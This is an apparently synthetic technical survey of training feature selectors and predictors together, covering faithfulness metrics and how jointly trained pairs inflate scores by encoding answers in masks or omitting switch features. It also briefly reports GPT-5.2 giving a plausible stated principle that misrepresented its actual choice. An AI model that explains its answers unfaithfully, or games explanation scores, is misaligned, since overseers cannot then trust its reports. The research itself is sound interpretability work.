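# Training models jointly with their explanation methods: designs, faithfulness and overfitted explanations

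## Predictors, explainers and what makes an explanation faithful

A machine-learning model turns an input into an answer, and with most modern models nobody can tell why it gave that answer by looking at the numbers inside. Most methods for explaining the answers are applied after the model has been trained, and how well they describe it varies from one model to the next. In a smaller body of research, researchers train the model and its explanation method together, or adjust one to fit the other, hoping to get explanations that describe the model more accurately. But this training can also make explanations score better on measures of accuracy without describing the model any better, and much of the later research is about telling these two outcomes apart.

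Suppose a bank's loan model, the *predictor*, uses four inputs, or features: income, existing debt, years in the current job and missed payments in the past year. For one applicant, it outputs a probability of 0.90 that she will repay. The *explainer* is the model or algorithm that produces an explanation of that output. It might score each feature's importance, with 0.30 for income, 0.15 for debt and close to zero for the other two. This list of scores is a *feature attribution*. An explainer that only picks the features that matter, here income and debt, is a *selector*. Its choice is recorded as a *mask* of 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 means the feature is kept and 0 means it is hidden. The predictor still needs four inputs, so each hidden feature is given a *replacement value*, which can be zero, the average applicant's figure or a random draw from other applicants' records. In text, the features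 are words, and the words that a model selects as the basis of its answer form a *rationale*. For a film review that the model labels negative, the rationale might be "dull" and "far too long".

Two explainers, LIME and SHAP, recur throughout the literature. LIME alters an input many times, records the predictor's outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

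### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier papers often conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the predictor relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge reads a convincing but false account of how a model predicted reoffending.

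Asking people to rate explanations can't establish whether the explanations are faithful, since people who could already see how the model works would not need them. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't establish this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a yes-or-no standard for faithfulness. An explanation is shorter than the model it describes, so it loses something, and it is more useful to ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input.

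More recently, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs. Explanations that 18 language models wrote of their own answers removed between 11 and 37 percent of observers' prediction errors. Some explanations were still badly misleading. Given a dilemma in which staying on course kills four men and swerving kills four women, GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was plausible, but an observer who relied on it would have predicted the wrong answer in the swapped case.

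### Scoring an explanation by hiding features

Training needs a number to improve, and the usual numbers come from hiding parts of the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with rationales marked by people, proposed two scores. Write m(x) for the probability that the predictor gives its own answer on the full input x, and r for the selected features. Then:

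comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

*Comprehensiveness* measures how much the answer changes when the selected features are removed, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* measures how much confidence in the answer drops when only the selected features remain, so lower is better.

Suppose the selector picks income and debt for the applicant above. With only those two kept, the loan model outputs 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. With those two hidden and the others kept, it outputs 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Both are good scores. An explanation that picked job tenure and missed payments instead would score poorly on both, with a sufficiency of 0.50 and a comprehensiveness of 0.05. Sign conventions differ between papers. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) subtracts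 in the other order for sufficiency, which makes higher better.

The raw values mean little without a baseline. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over selections of several sizes and got a comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, against 0.058 for words in random order. In the same experiment, the more plausible explanations were less faithful. Attention weights, which are numbers inside many language models that set how much each word's representation contributes, agreed more closely than LIME with the words people had marked, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.129. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still uses the two scores.

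Tests that hide features can give the model inputs unlike any it was trained on. If zeros replace income and debt, the loan model receives an applicant with no income, no debts and nine years in a steady job. Nobody like that appears in its training data, so training didn't determine what it should output for her. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that if performance drops after features are removed, the cause may be either the lost information or the strangeness of the altered input.

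*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) extends the argument with an extreme case. A language model is trained to label single words as positive or negative, and one of its answers is then explained by replacing the word with a special placeholder. The explanation depends on the model's output for the placeholder, which never occurred in training. That output depends largely on the model's design, random starting weights and training settings. Readers expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but here it mostly does not.

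The effect is also large in realistic tasks. Hase and colleagues trained a second set of text classifiers on ordinary inputs plus copies with most of the words hidden at random, so that inputs with gaps were no longer unfamiliar. Test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations found by random search dropped from 55.8 to 31.6 points. They attribute such drops to how easily a few unfamiliar gaps can push a model's confidence to zero or one when it wasn't trained on such inputs. If they are right, much of the higher score came from the gaps themselves.

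The same problem occurs with images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. The errors were consistently biased towards "healthy", so averaging over many masks would not cancel them.

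### Explaining the data or explaining the model

Asking which features matter for repayment can mean asking about borrowers or about the bank's model, and explanation methods differ in which question they answer. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but they deliberately left out body mass index. They then computed two kinds of Shapley values. *Interventional* Shapley values, which fill in unknown features without regard to the known ones, gave body mass index no credit. *Observational* Shapley values fill in unknown features with values that tend to accompany the known ones. Because heavier people tend to have larger waists, this method gave body mass index some of the credit even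 though the model did not use it.

Interventional and observational rankings suit different purposes. For a loan model, Chen and colleagues reset applicants' features to the average one at a time, most important first. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking, which makes it more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what would lower that risk. In a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a drug response, the observational ranking found more of the 40. When several genes carry nearly the same information, a biologist doesn't care which of them one fitted model happens to use.

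Faithfulness, as defined above, concerns the model. This definition favours the interventional approach, but that approach breaks the links between features and so gives the predictor the impossible combinations that make scores unreliable. Researchers still disagree about which approach to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who reject it for risk management because of these impossible combinations.

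Changing only the training target can change what a feature selector's output describes. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, point out that a selector trained against the true labels finds features that predict the outcome, while the same procedure trained against a finished classifier's outputs explains that classifier. The result is easy to misread when a selector learns to pick features for a fixed predictor but is trained against the true labels. It then describes how the selector and predictor work as a pair, not how the predictor alone reaches its answers.

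### Three arrangements for training

In *joint training*, selector and predictor learn at the same time. The selector receives the full input and outputs a mask, and the predictor receives only what the mask lets through. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the common objective as the average, over the training data and the selector's masks, of

log q(y | masked x) − λR(s)

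Here q(y | masked x) is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label y, R(s) grows with the number of features the mask s keeps, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the total. L2X and INVASE, two early selectors of this type, follow this scheme but limit the selection in different ways.

The second arrangement trains an explainer for a finished predictor, without changing the predictor. This is mostly done for speed. SHAP has to run the predictor many times for every input, whereas an *amortised explainer* is a network trained to produce the attribution in one pass. In a test on marketing data, *FastSHAP* (2021) matched the accuracy of estimators that needed hundreds of runs of the predictor. This is a form of *disjoint training*, because the predictor never learns from the explainer's output.

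The third arrangement fixes the explanation algorithm and changes the predictor to suit it. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) presents ExpO, a method that adds a penalty to the predictor's training loss. For each training input, ExpO samples nearby points, computes the predictor's outputs there, fits a linear formula to them and penalizes the predictor for the remaining error. As it trains, the predictor becomes easier to describe with the local linear formulas that LIME produces. On test data, the explanations' error around each input fell by at least about 25 percent, often by more than half, and prediction accuracy held steady or rose slightly.

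These arrangements lie between two older camps, which Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) call post-hoc and intrinsic in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. The post-hoc camp explains any model after it has been trained. The intrinsic camp holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained faithfully, and builds models such as decision trees, whose structure is the explanation. Madsen and colleagues think both have disappointed. Post-hoc methods have no control over the model and keep failing later tests. Intrinsic designs often constrain only one part of a network. Attention, for example, computes a readable weighted sum, but earlier layers have already combined information from different words, so the weight on a position may not measure the importance of the word there. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof.

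Madsen and colleagues propose a middle ground, the "learn-to-faithfully-explain" paradigm, which optimises the model so that a given explanation method becomes faithful, without constraining the architecture. Joint training and ExpO fit this description. Training an explainer for a fixed predictor is closer to post-hoc explanation, though Madsen and colleagues discuss disjoint set-ups under the same heading, as a way to fix problems with joint training.

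In their account, the paradigm assumes that the model need not lose predictive performance and that "the relaxed faithfulness metric used for optimization is a sufficient approximation". In ExpO, for example, Plumb and colleagues replace LIME with a plain linear fit on a few sampled points, because running LIME at every training step could be too slow and its output may not vary smoothly enough for the training algorithm to follow. Faithfulness has no agreed formula, so a score such as sufficiency or local error stands in for it, and training optimises only an approximation of that score that is faster to compute. Wherever the approximation differs from the score, or the score differs from faithfulness, training can improve the number without improving the explanation.

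### What it means to overfit an explanation

In the ordinary sense, a model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. For explanations, "overfitting" can refer to at least three different failures.

A predictor and explainer may score well on faithfulness without the explanation being faithful. A jointly trained selector can do this by *encoding* the answer in its choice of features. L2X, for example, reached 96 percent accuracy on handwritten digits with a single selected pixel per image. Hsia and colleagues deliberately inflated a score with a wrapper that detects masked film reviews and adjusts the predictor's confidence on them. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. These results came from test reviews, so testing on fresh data does not by itself protect against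 this failure.

A predictor may also fit one explainer, or one kind of masking, too closely. ExpO training might make a loan model easier to explain with LIME but not with other explainers. Plumb and colleagues checked this with MAPLE, an explainer that learns from the data which points count as neighbours. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) reports that training for LIME's neighbourhoods also improved MAPLE's explanations. This is somewhat reassuring, though both explainers fit local linear formulas. The evidence on masking is more concerning. When Senetaire and colleagues varied the constant that replaced hidden features in a synthetic dataset, both accuracy and the quality of the selections dropped sharply once the constant was outside the range from −1 to 1.

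Finally, the gain may hold only on data similar to the training data. Plumb and colleagues tested on points absent from training, but those points came from the same datasets. A harder test is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Madsen and colleagues warn that a trained explainer may give unfaithful explanations under distribution shift even when it cannot encode the answer. Suppose the bank trains its loan model and selector on salaried employees and later opens applications to the self-employed. The predictor's output for the new applicants may depend mainly on debt, while the selector still picks income, as it learned to do for salaried employees.

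## Training a feature selector and a predictor together

In joint training, the selector and the predictor both change to raise one shared score, the average over the training data and the selector's masks of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)

where m(x, s) is the input x after the mask s has hidden some of its features.

### What the objective rewards

The first term is zero when the predictor gives the correct label y a probability of one, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The second term penalizes the explanation. R(s) is usually the number of features kept, so each one adds λ to the penalty.

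Suppose the loan applicant repaid, and the predictor gives that outcome a probability of 0.90 from all four features and 0.85 from income and debt alone. If λ is 0.05, showing all four features scores log 0.90 − 0.20 = −0.31, and showing only income and debt scores log 0.85 − 0.10 = −0.26, so the shorter explanation is better. If λ is 0.01, the scores are −0.15 and −0.18, so showing all four features is better.

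Without a penalty, the selector can keep every feature for every input. Senetaire and colleagues note that the networks' starting weights sometimes prevent this, but only by luck, and that the best λ is difficult to find in practice. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) ran INVASE on synthetic data with 100 features, only two of which affected the label. They tuned λ in the usual way, by the predictor's performance on held-out data. This favoured λ = 1.2, at which the median run found neither of the two features. At λ = 0.6, the median run selected exactly those two, but the tuning procedure gave no reason to choose that value.

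The objective can be derived in two ways. INVASE starts from the goal of finding the smallest set of features that leaves the distribution of the label unchanged, so that p(y | selected features) = p(y | x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two distributions, here equals the average of log p(y | x) minus the average of log p(y | selected features). The selection doesn't affect the first average, so closing the gap means raising the second. L2X starts from mutual information, which measures how much the selected features reduce uncertainty about the label. This equals the average of log p(y | selected features) plus a constant, so both derivations lead to maximizing the same quantity.

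The true p(y | selected features) is unknown, so a network q approximates it. The average of log q is never higher than the average of log p, and the two are equal only when q matches p. Training the predictor q therefore raises the estimate towards the true value, while training the selector raises the true value itself. This assumes that the predictor's output depends only on the values of the selected features, and the cheating described below breaks that assumption.

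INVASE takes y from the dataset's labels. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, designed L2X to explain a finished model, so L2X takes y from that model's outputs. The network trained alongside the selector is then a substitute for the finished model, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X implicitly trains it to match that model's predictions. In both methods, the selector can encode y in its choice of features, because the network that scores those choices also learns from them.

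### One training step

For each applicant in a small training batch, an INVASE-style selector reads all four features and outputs a probability of keeping each one, say 0.8 for income, 0.7 for debt, 0.2 for job tenure and 0.1 for missed payments. Four weighted coin flips turn these probabilities into a mask. The mask 1, 1, 0, 0 has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.40. With this mask, the predictor receives the income and debt figures, with zeros for the other two features, and outputs 0.85. With λ = 0.05, this draw scores −0.26.

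Both networks then adjust their weights. The predictor does this in the usual way. Backpropagation works backwards through the calculation to find how fast the score changes with each weight (the gradient), and each weight moves a small step in the direction that raises the score.

The backward calculation fails for the selector because it has to pass through the coin flips. If the selector's probability for debt rises from 0.70 to 0.71, almost every flip comes out as before, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Occasionally the flip does change, but then the mask jumps from 0 to 1, which doesn't give a usable slope either.

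The average score over all possible masks changes smoothly with the selector's probabilities, so computing it would solve the problem, but there are usually too many masks. Four features have only 16 possible masks, while a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴. Even choosing exactly 10 words from a 400-word review allows more than 10¹⁹ selections. L2X and INVASE instead estimate the gradient from a few random draws, in quite different ways.

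### L2X: a smooth approximation to choosing

L2X replaces the hard choice with a soft one that has a gradient. The selector gives each feature i a probability pᵢ of being the one picked in a single draw. L2X then takes a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature and computes

Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The noise Gᵢ is distributed so that picking the feature with the largest log pᵢ + Gᵢ would select feature i with probability exactly pᵢ. The second formula replaces this choice with weights that add up to one. The temperature τ controls how close the weights come to selecting a single feature.

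Suppose the selector's probabilities for the loan features are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and −0.4. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.42, 0.34, 0.19 and 0.05, so they are spread over several features. At 0.1, the value that Chen, Song and colleagues used, the weights are 0.89, 0.11 and nearly 0 for the last two. This nearly selects income alone, but every step is still smooth, so backpropagation can run from the predictor's output to the selector's parameters.

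To select k features, L2X makes k such draws and gives each feature the largest weight it received in any of them. It multiplies the input by these weights, which pushes unselected features towards zero. After training, L2X drops the noise and ranks the features with a single pass through the selector network. The top k features form the explanation.

The user sets k in advance, which replaces the penalty λR(s), but k is the same for every input, so an applicant whom the bank rejects purely for missed payments still gets an explanation with k features. The k draws are also independent, so the same feature can be drawn more than once, leaving fewer than k features in the selection. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) gives the example of a film review with fewer words than the limit. L2X still left some words out, and the sentiment model's confidence fell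 from 0.93 to 0.52. A sampler that draws a whole subset at once kept the full review, but it improved results on the paper's benchmarks by at most 1 percent.

### INVASE: trial, error and a baseline

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) keeps the coin flips and uses a technique from reinforcement learning so that the number of selected features can vary from input to input. The selector tries a mask, and the reward it receives makes it more or less likely to try that mask again. INVASE uses an *actor-critic* version of this technique, with the selector as the actor and the predictor as the critic. The predictor's output determines the reward.

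INVASE also trains a third network, the *baseline*, which predicts the label from all the features. With b for its output, the reward for a mask is

log q(y | m(x, s)) − log b(y | x) − λ × (number of features kept)

The selector's weights then move along

reward × gradient of log π(s | x)

where π(s | x) is the probability that the selector gave to the mask it drew, such as the 0.40 above. This probability is a smooth function of the selector's weights, so it has an ordinary gradient. The predictor contributes only a number, and nothing has to pass backwards through the coin flips.

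Suppose the baseline predicts a 0.90 probability that the applicant will repay. The mask that keeps income and debt gets a reward of log 0.85 − log 0.90 − 0.10 = −0.16. A mask that keeps job tenure and missed payments, from which the predictor outputs 0.40, gets log 0.40 − log 0.90 − 0.10 = −0.91. Both rewards are negative, so each update makes the sampled mask less likely, but the second reward is nearly six times as large in magnitude. Over many draws, probability shifts towards the mask that keeps income and debt.

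Rewards of this kind are noisy. An applicant who defaults unexpectedly produces a very bad score whatever the mask, and the selector could learn a spurious pattern from it. The baseline also predicts this applicant badly, so subtracting its score removes much of what is unrelated to the selection. Jethani and colleagues note that the baseline's term leaves the objective unchanged because it doesn't depend on the selector or the predictor. *Uncertainty-aware INVASE* (Zhong and Zhang, 2021) later kept this reward for breast cancer diagnosis and added a bonus that steers the selector towards cases where the predictor is uncertain.

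INVASE's flexibility comes with a longer running time. In a test by Ellinson and colleagues on synthetic data, with 10,000 rows for training and 10,000 to explain, L2X took three seconds and INVASE took almost 79 minutes. Part of the difference arises because the published code is set to run INVASE for 10,000 passes over the data. However, on three datasets where the relevant features change from row to row, INVASE found 83 to 90 percent of them, while L2X found 44 to 53 percent. With a million training rows, L2X found 83 to 91 percent, but on two of the three datasets about 30 percent of the features it selected were still irrelevant.

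### How the pair cheats

The simplest problem in which a faithful explanation needs two features has two coins that each land on 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Given either coin alone, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A selector could show only coin 1 whenever the label is 0, and only coin 2 whenever the label is 1.

| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Label | Predictor receives | Prediction |
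|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, hidden | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, hidden | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | hidden, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | hidden, 0 | 1 |

The selector computes the label from both coins and encodes it in the choice of mask. The predictor is right every time because it uses only which coin is missing and ignores the value of the coin it sees. "Coin 1" is useless as an explanation, since coin 1 alone gives no information about the label.

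This solution nevertheless scores highest under the objective. Showing both coins scores log 1 − 2λ = −2λ. Showing one coin, chosen independently of the class, scores log 0.5 − λ, or about −0.69 − λ. The code scores log 1 − λ = −λ, which is higher than both for every positive λ, so tuning λ cannot fix the problem. The code can also arise without anyone designing it. If the selector happens to show coin 1 slightly more often for class 0 early in training, the predictor improves the score by learning that association, and the selector then improves it further by strengthening the association.

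For this to work, the predictor must be able to tell a hidden feature from a visible one. INVASE's theory marks hidden features with a symbol that no real feature can take. In practice the usual marker is zero, and Ellinson and colleagues observe that any fixed constant works for a continuous feature, because the feature almost never takes exactly that value. The literature survey *INVASE* (2021) presents INVASE's equations with the mask as a second input to the predictor, so the predictor doesn't have to infer which features are hidden.

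### One feature is enough

Jethani and colleagues proved that the same trick applies far beyond the coin example. Their first lemma assumes that there are at least as many features as classes, that the input fully determines the label, and that the penalty grows with each added feature. The selector then picks at most one feature per input at the optimum of the joint objective.

The proof relies on counting the possible masks. A mask that keeps at most one of D features can take D + 1 forms, since it keeps either nothing or one of the D features. That is enough to give every class its own mask. The selector classifies the input and sends the mask for that class, and the predictor looks up the class from the mask and answers perfectly. Any solution that keeps more features incurs a higher penalty without predicting any better, so it scores lower. The chosen feature doesn't have to be relevant,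 so in an image it could be a pixel in an empty corner.

Handwritten digits easily meet these conditions, with 10 classes and 784 pixels. This is why L2X could reach 96 percent accuracy from a single pixel per image. The researchers tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels and took the smallest whose accuracy came within five points of the 97.8 percent that a classifier achieved on whole images. This is a reasonable way to balance brevity against accuracy, but it selected the most extreme code available. A separate model that had never trained with the selector classified only 11.4 percent of the digits correctly from the same pixels, barely better than guessing. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1 to 50.3 percent in the same check.

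The problem remains when labels are uncertain, as real labels usually are. In another result, Jethani and colleagues treat each mask as an index into a list of probability statements, such as "70 percent likely to repay". For an image with 784 pixels, there are 307,721 possible masks that keep at most two pixels. A selector could therefore transmit a very finely graded probability while showing almost none of the image.

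These results describe the best attainable score, which training often doesn't reach. L2X's original tests included a noisy problem similar to the coin problem, in which the label depends on the product of two features out of ten and neither is informative alone. L2X ranked the right pair about as well as the best competing methods. But Chen, Song and colleagues had set k to 2, the true number of relevant features, so dropping one would not have improved the score. INVASE can improve its score by dropping features, yet in Ellinson and colleagues' runs on an 11-feature version, its median run still selected exactly the right two.

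Another early test suggests that L2X wasn't simply encoding the answer in its choice of features. Chen, Song and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 3s from 8s, divided each image into 49 patches and let L2X keep four. With the rest of the image blanked out, the classifier gave its original answer 95.8 percent of the time. The classifier was trained before the selector existed, so it couldn't have learned a code from the selector. Mostly blank images were unfamiliar to the classifier, but the result suggests that the four patches contained real information about the digit.

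### Features that decide which others matter

A subtler failure concerns *switch features*, which Jethani and colleagues call control flow features. Their example is predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart images are the best guide to the patient's prospects. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin matters for every patient because it determines which test to look at.

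A jointly trained selector can leave the troponin value out of the features it selects and still use it. Depending on the value, the selector passes either the heart images or the X-ray to the predictor. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which test it receives, and apply the right rule. A doctor who reads the explanations would not learn that troponin played a part.

The second lemma generalizes this. Suppose the label comes from a decision tree in which switch features decide the branch and each branch ends in a rule that uses its own distinct set of features. If the penalty grows with each added feature, the optimum of the joint objective leaves out the features that appear only in the branching. The proof compares a selector that shows both the switch features and those in the final rule with one that shows only those in the final rule. The predictor can do as well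 as possible with either, since each set of features identifies its branch, but the second selector incurs a smaller penalty because it shows fewer features.

This is harder to spot than a single pixel in the corner of an image, because the features in the explanation matter and their values feed into the prediction. The explanation leaves out the feature that made them relevant.

Jethani and colleagues tested the lemma on three synthetic datasets with 11 features. In each, the sign of the eleventh feature decides which of two formulas generates the label, and the formulas use different features, so every explanation should include the eleventh. L2X included it for 24, 31 and 62 percent of inputs in the three datasets, and INVASE for 41, 47 and 38 percent. The lemma implies 0 percent at the optimum. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's nonzero figures to incomplete optimisation, and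 L2X's to a limit k that sometimes left room for the eleventh feature.

Prediction accuracy did not reveal the problem. On the first dataset, INVASE's accuracy was 71.3 percent, slightly higher than that of a method that selected the switch feature for every input.

### When only the range matters

One lemma requires that there be no more classes than features, and the other requires that every branch use a different set of features. Ellinson and colleagues removed both conditions. They consider any feature that affects the label only through the range it falls in. Their example is a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. A feature can also be a switch by affecting the outcome directly, as temperature does for an ice cream seller who makes sales only on days of at least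 25°C.

Suppose we change an honest selector, which always shows the temperature, so that it hides the temperature on warm days. The predictor learns to treat a hidden temperature as "warm". Only the range matters, so the predictor doesn't need the exact temperature, and its predictions are as good as before on every day. On warm days the explanation is one feature shorter, so the new selector and predictor together score better than the honest pair. This argument holds for numerical outcomes as well as classes, whether or not the branches share features.

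Ellinson and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between two losses. The intended loss uses the probability of the outcome given the values of the selected features. The loss minimized in training uses the probability given the masked input, which also reveals which features are missing. When the selector has access to all the features, the choice of which ones to mask can itself carry information about the outcome. The two losses therefore have different minimizers, even if the network is trained perfectly.

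The argument also shows that the highest rate at which cheating can miss a switch feature is at least the probability of the feature's most common range. The selector can hide the feature throughout any one range, and choosing the most common range omits it most often. If 60 percent of days are warm, there is a cheating pair that beats the honest one and omits temperature on 60 percent of days. In the synthetic datasets, the switch feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the lower bound is 50 percent.

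This bound guarantees only that such a solution exists, and Ellinson and colleagues say explicitly that training may never find it. The rate can also exceed 50 percent. In these datasets the two branches use different features, so Jethani and colleagues' second lemma also applies, and the best-scoring solution omits the switch feature every time.

Over 20 runs on each of three datasets nearly identical to those of Jethani and colleagues, INVASE identified the switch feature for about 51 percent of inputs and L2X for about 58 percent. Ellinson and colleagues argue that these rates support their analysis because they are close to 50 percent. The evidence is strong for INVASE, which missed almost no other relevant features. When they added the switch feature wherever INVASE had missed it, the share of relevant features found rose from between 83 and 90 percent to at least 99.8 percent on all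 three datasets.

L2X's 58 percent is weaker evidence. L2X had to select five of the 11 features, and a random five would include the switch feature 45 percent of the time. It also missed about half of the relevant features, so its failures on the switch feature may come more from poor selection in general than from any code.

INVASE's results also varied a good deal around its average. In another experiment, Ellinson and colleagues correlated the features and ran each method once per dataset at each level of correlation. Averaged over the three datasets, INVASE identified the switch feature, which determines which other features matter, for 55 percent of inputs with no correlation, 6 percent at a correlation of 0.1, and 84 percent at the highest correlation. In the runs at 0.1, training came close to the optimum that the second lemma describes.

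## Keeping the selector from passing the answer to the predictor

A selector can encode the answer in its choice of features only if the predictor can detect which features are missing and learns which answer their absence signals. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed alongside their proofs, prevents the predictor from learning this by training it only on random masks. Hide&Seek, from Ellinson and colleagues, makes missing features hard to detect by filling each gap with values from other rows of the data.

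### REAL-X: a predictor trained on random masks

REAL-X has a selector and a predictor like INVASE's, but it trains them on different masks. For each input, it flips a fair coin for every feature to get a mask r, and adjusts the predictor to raise

log q(y | m(x, r))

It also draws a mask s from the selector's probabilities, and adjusts the selector to raise

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ × (number of features kept)

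The predictor's output appears in both formulas, but only the first formula changes the predictor's weights.

Suppose the coin flips for the loan applicant give 0, 1, 0, 1, while the selector proposes 1, 1, 0, 0. The predictor learns to predict repayment from her debt and missed payments. The selector learns how well that predictor does with her income and debt. Because the flips don't depend on the applicant, income is missing as often for people who repay as for people who default, so its absence doesn't help predict repayment. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictor's output approaches the true probability of the label given the visible features, which is what the objective was meant to measure.

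Training can alternate between updating the predictor and the selector, or it can finish the predictor before starting the selector. Jethani and colleagues found that both orders work about equally well. They estimate the selector's gradient with REBAR, which scores sampled masks as INVASE does and reduces the noise in the estimate with a smooth approximation like L2X's.

In the exclusive-or problem with two coins, the predictor now has these options:

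| Mask | Probability given to the correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both coins | 1 | −2λ |
| One coin | 0.5 | −0.69 − λ |
| Neither coin | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Under joint training, the one-coin code scored −λ and beat the honest explanation at every λ. Here it always scores worse than showing nothing. Showing both coins beats showing neither when λ, the penalty per feature, is below (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. Above that, the selector shows nothing. That explanation is also useless, but obviously so, and lowering λ fixes it.

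Training the predictor on random masks also makes the selector more likely to include switch features. The predictor sees heart images from patients with both normal and abnormal troponin, so it can't infer the troponin result from being given heart images. The selector has to include the troponin value to get the better prediction, and it will if the improvement exceeds λ. On the three synthetic datasets where INVASE and L2X often left out the switch feature, REAL-X selected it for every input.

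REAL-X also estimates gradients differently from the older methods, and that difference might have explained the improvement. To test this, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, a jointly trained method with REAL-X's gradient estimator and penalty. BASE-X selected the switch feature for only 35, 25 and 27 percent of inputs in the three datasets, so the improvement comes from the random masks.

### EVAL-X: the same idea as a test

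Jethani and colleagues also used random masking to test other methods. They train a separate network, EVAL-X, to predict the label from randomly masked inputs, without any contact with the selector under test. After training, EVAL-X receives the features the selector chose. It can use any real evidence about the label in those features, but it does badly if they only carry a code shared by the selector and its own predictor, because it never learned that code.

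On handwritten digits, the percentages of correct predictions were:

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The four methods are hard to tell apart when judged by their own predictors. The BASE-X row is the most informative because BASE-X differs from REAL-X in being trained jointly, and it loses 36 points while REAL-X loses seven. For some 1s and 7s, BASE-X kept a few pixels or none, so an almost empty image itself indicated the digit.

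The comparison favours REAL-X somewhat, because its predictor and EVAL-X are trained the same way. REAL-X still loses seven points when EVAL-X replaces its predictor, probably because the selector adapted its masks to quirks of the predictor it was trained with. EVAL-X also can't detect every kind of encoding, since a selector that has predicted the answer may show only the genuine evidence that supports that answer.

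A second test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. With their own predictors, all four methods were right on 74 to 75 percent of test images. When EVAL-X made the predictions instead, accuracy was 70.3 percent with REAL-X's selections but only 51.7 to 54.0 percent with the others, little better than guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the methods' selections for 50 of the test images, shown in random order, by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

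The radiologists judged plausibility, and there were only two of them. But their judgement doesn't depend on the method that REAL-X and EVAL-X share, so it partly addresses the concern about that comparison.

### What random masking costs

REAL-X's predictor must handle every subset of the features, but the fair coin flips that choose its training subsets rarely produce very small or very large ones. On a 784-pixel image, the flips keep about 392 pixels, and almost always between 350 and 434. An explanation that keeps 40 pixels therefore gives the predictor a kind of input that was practically absent from its training.

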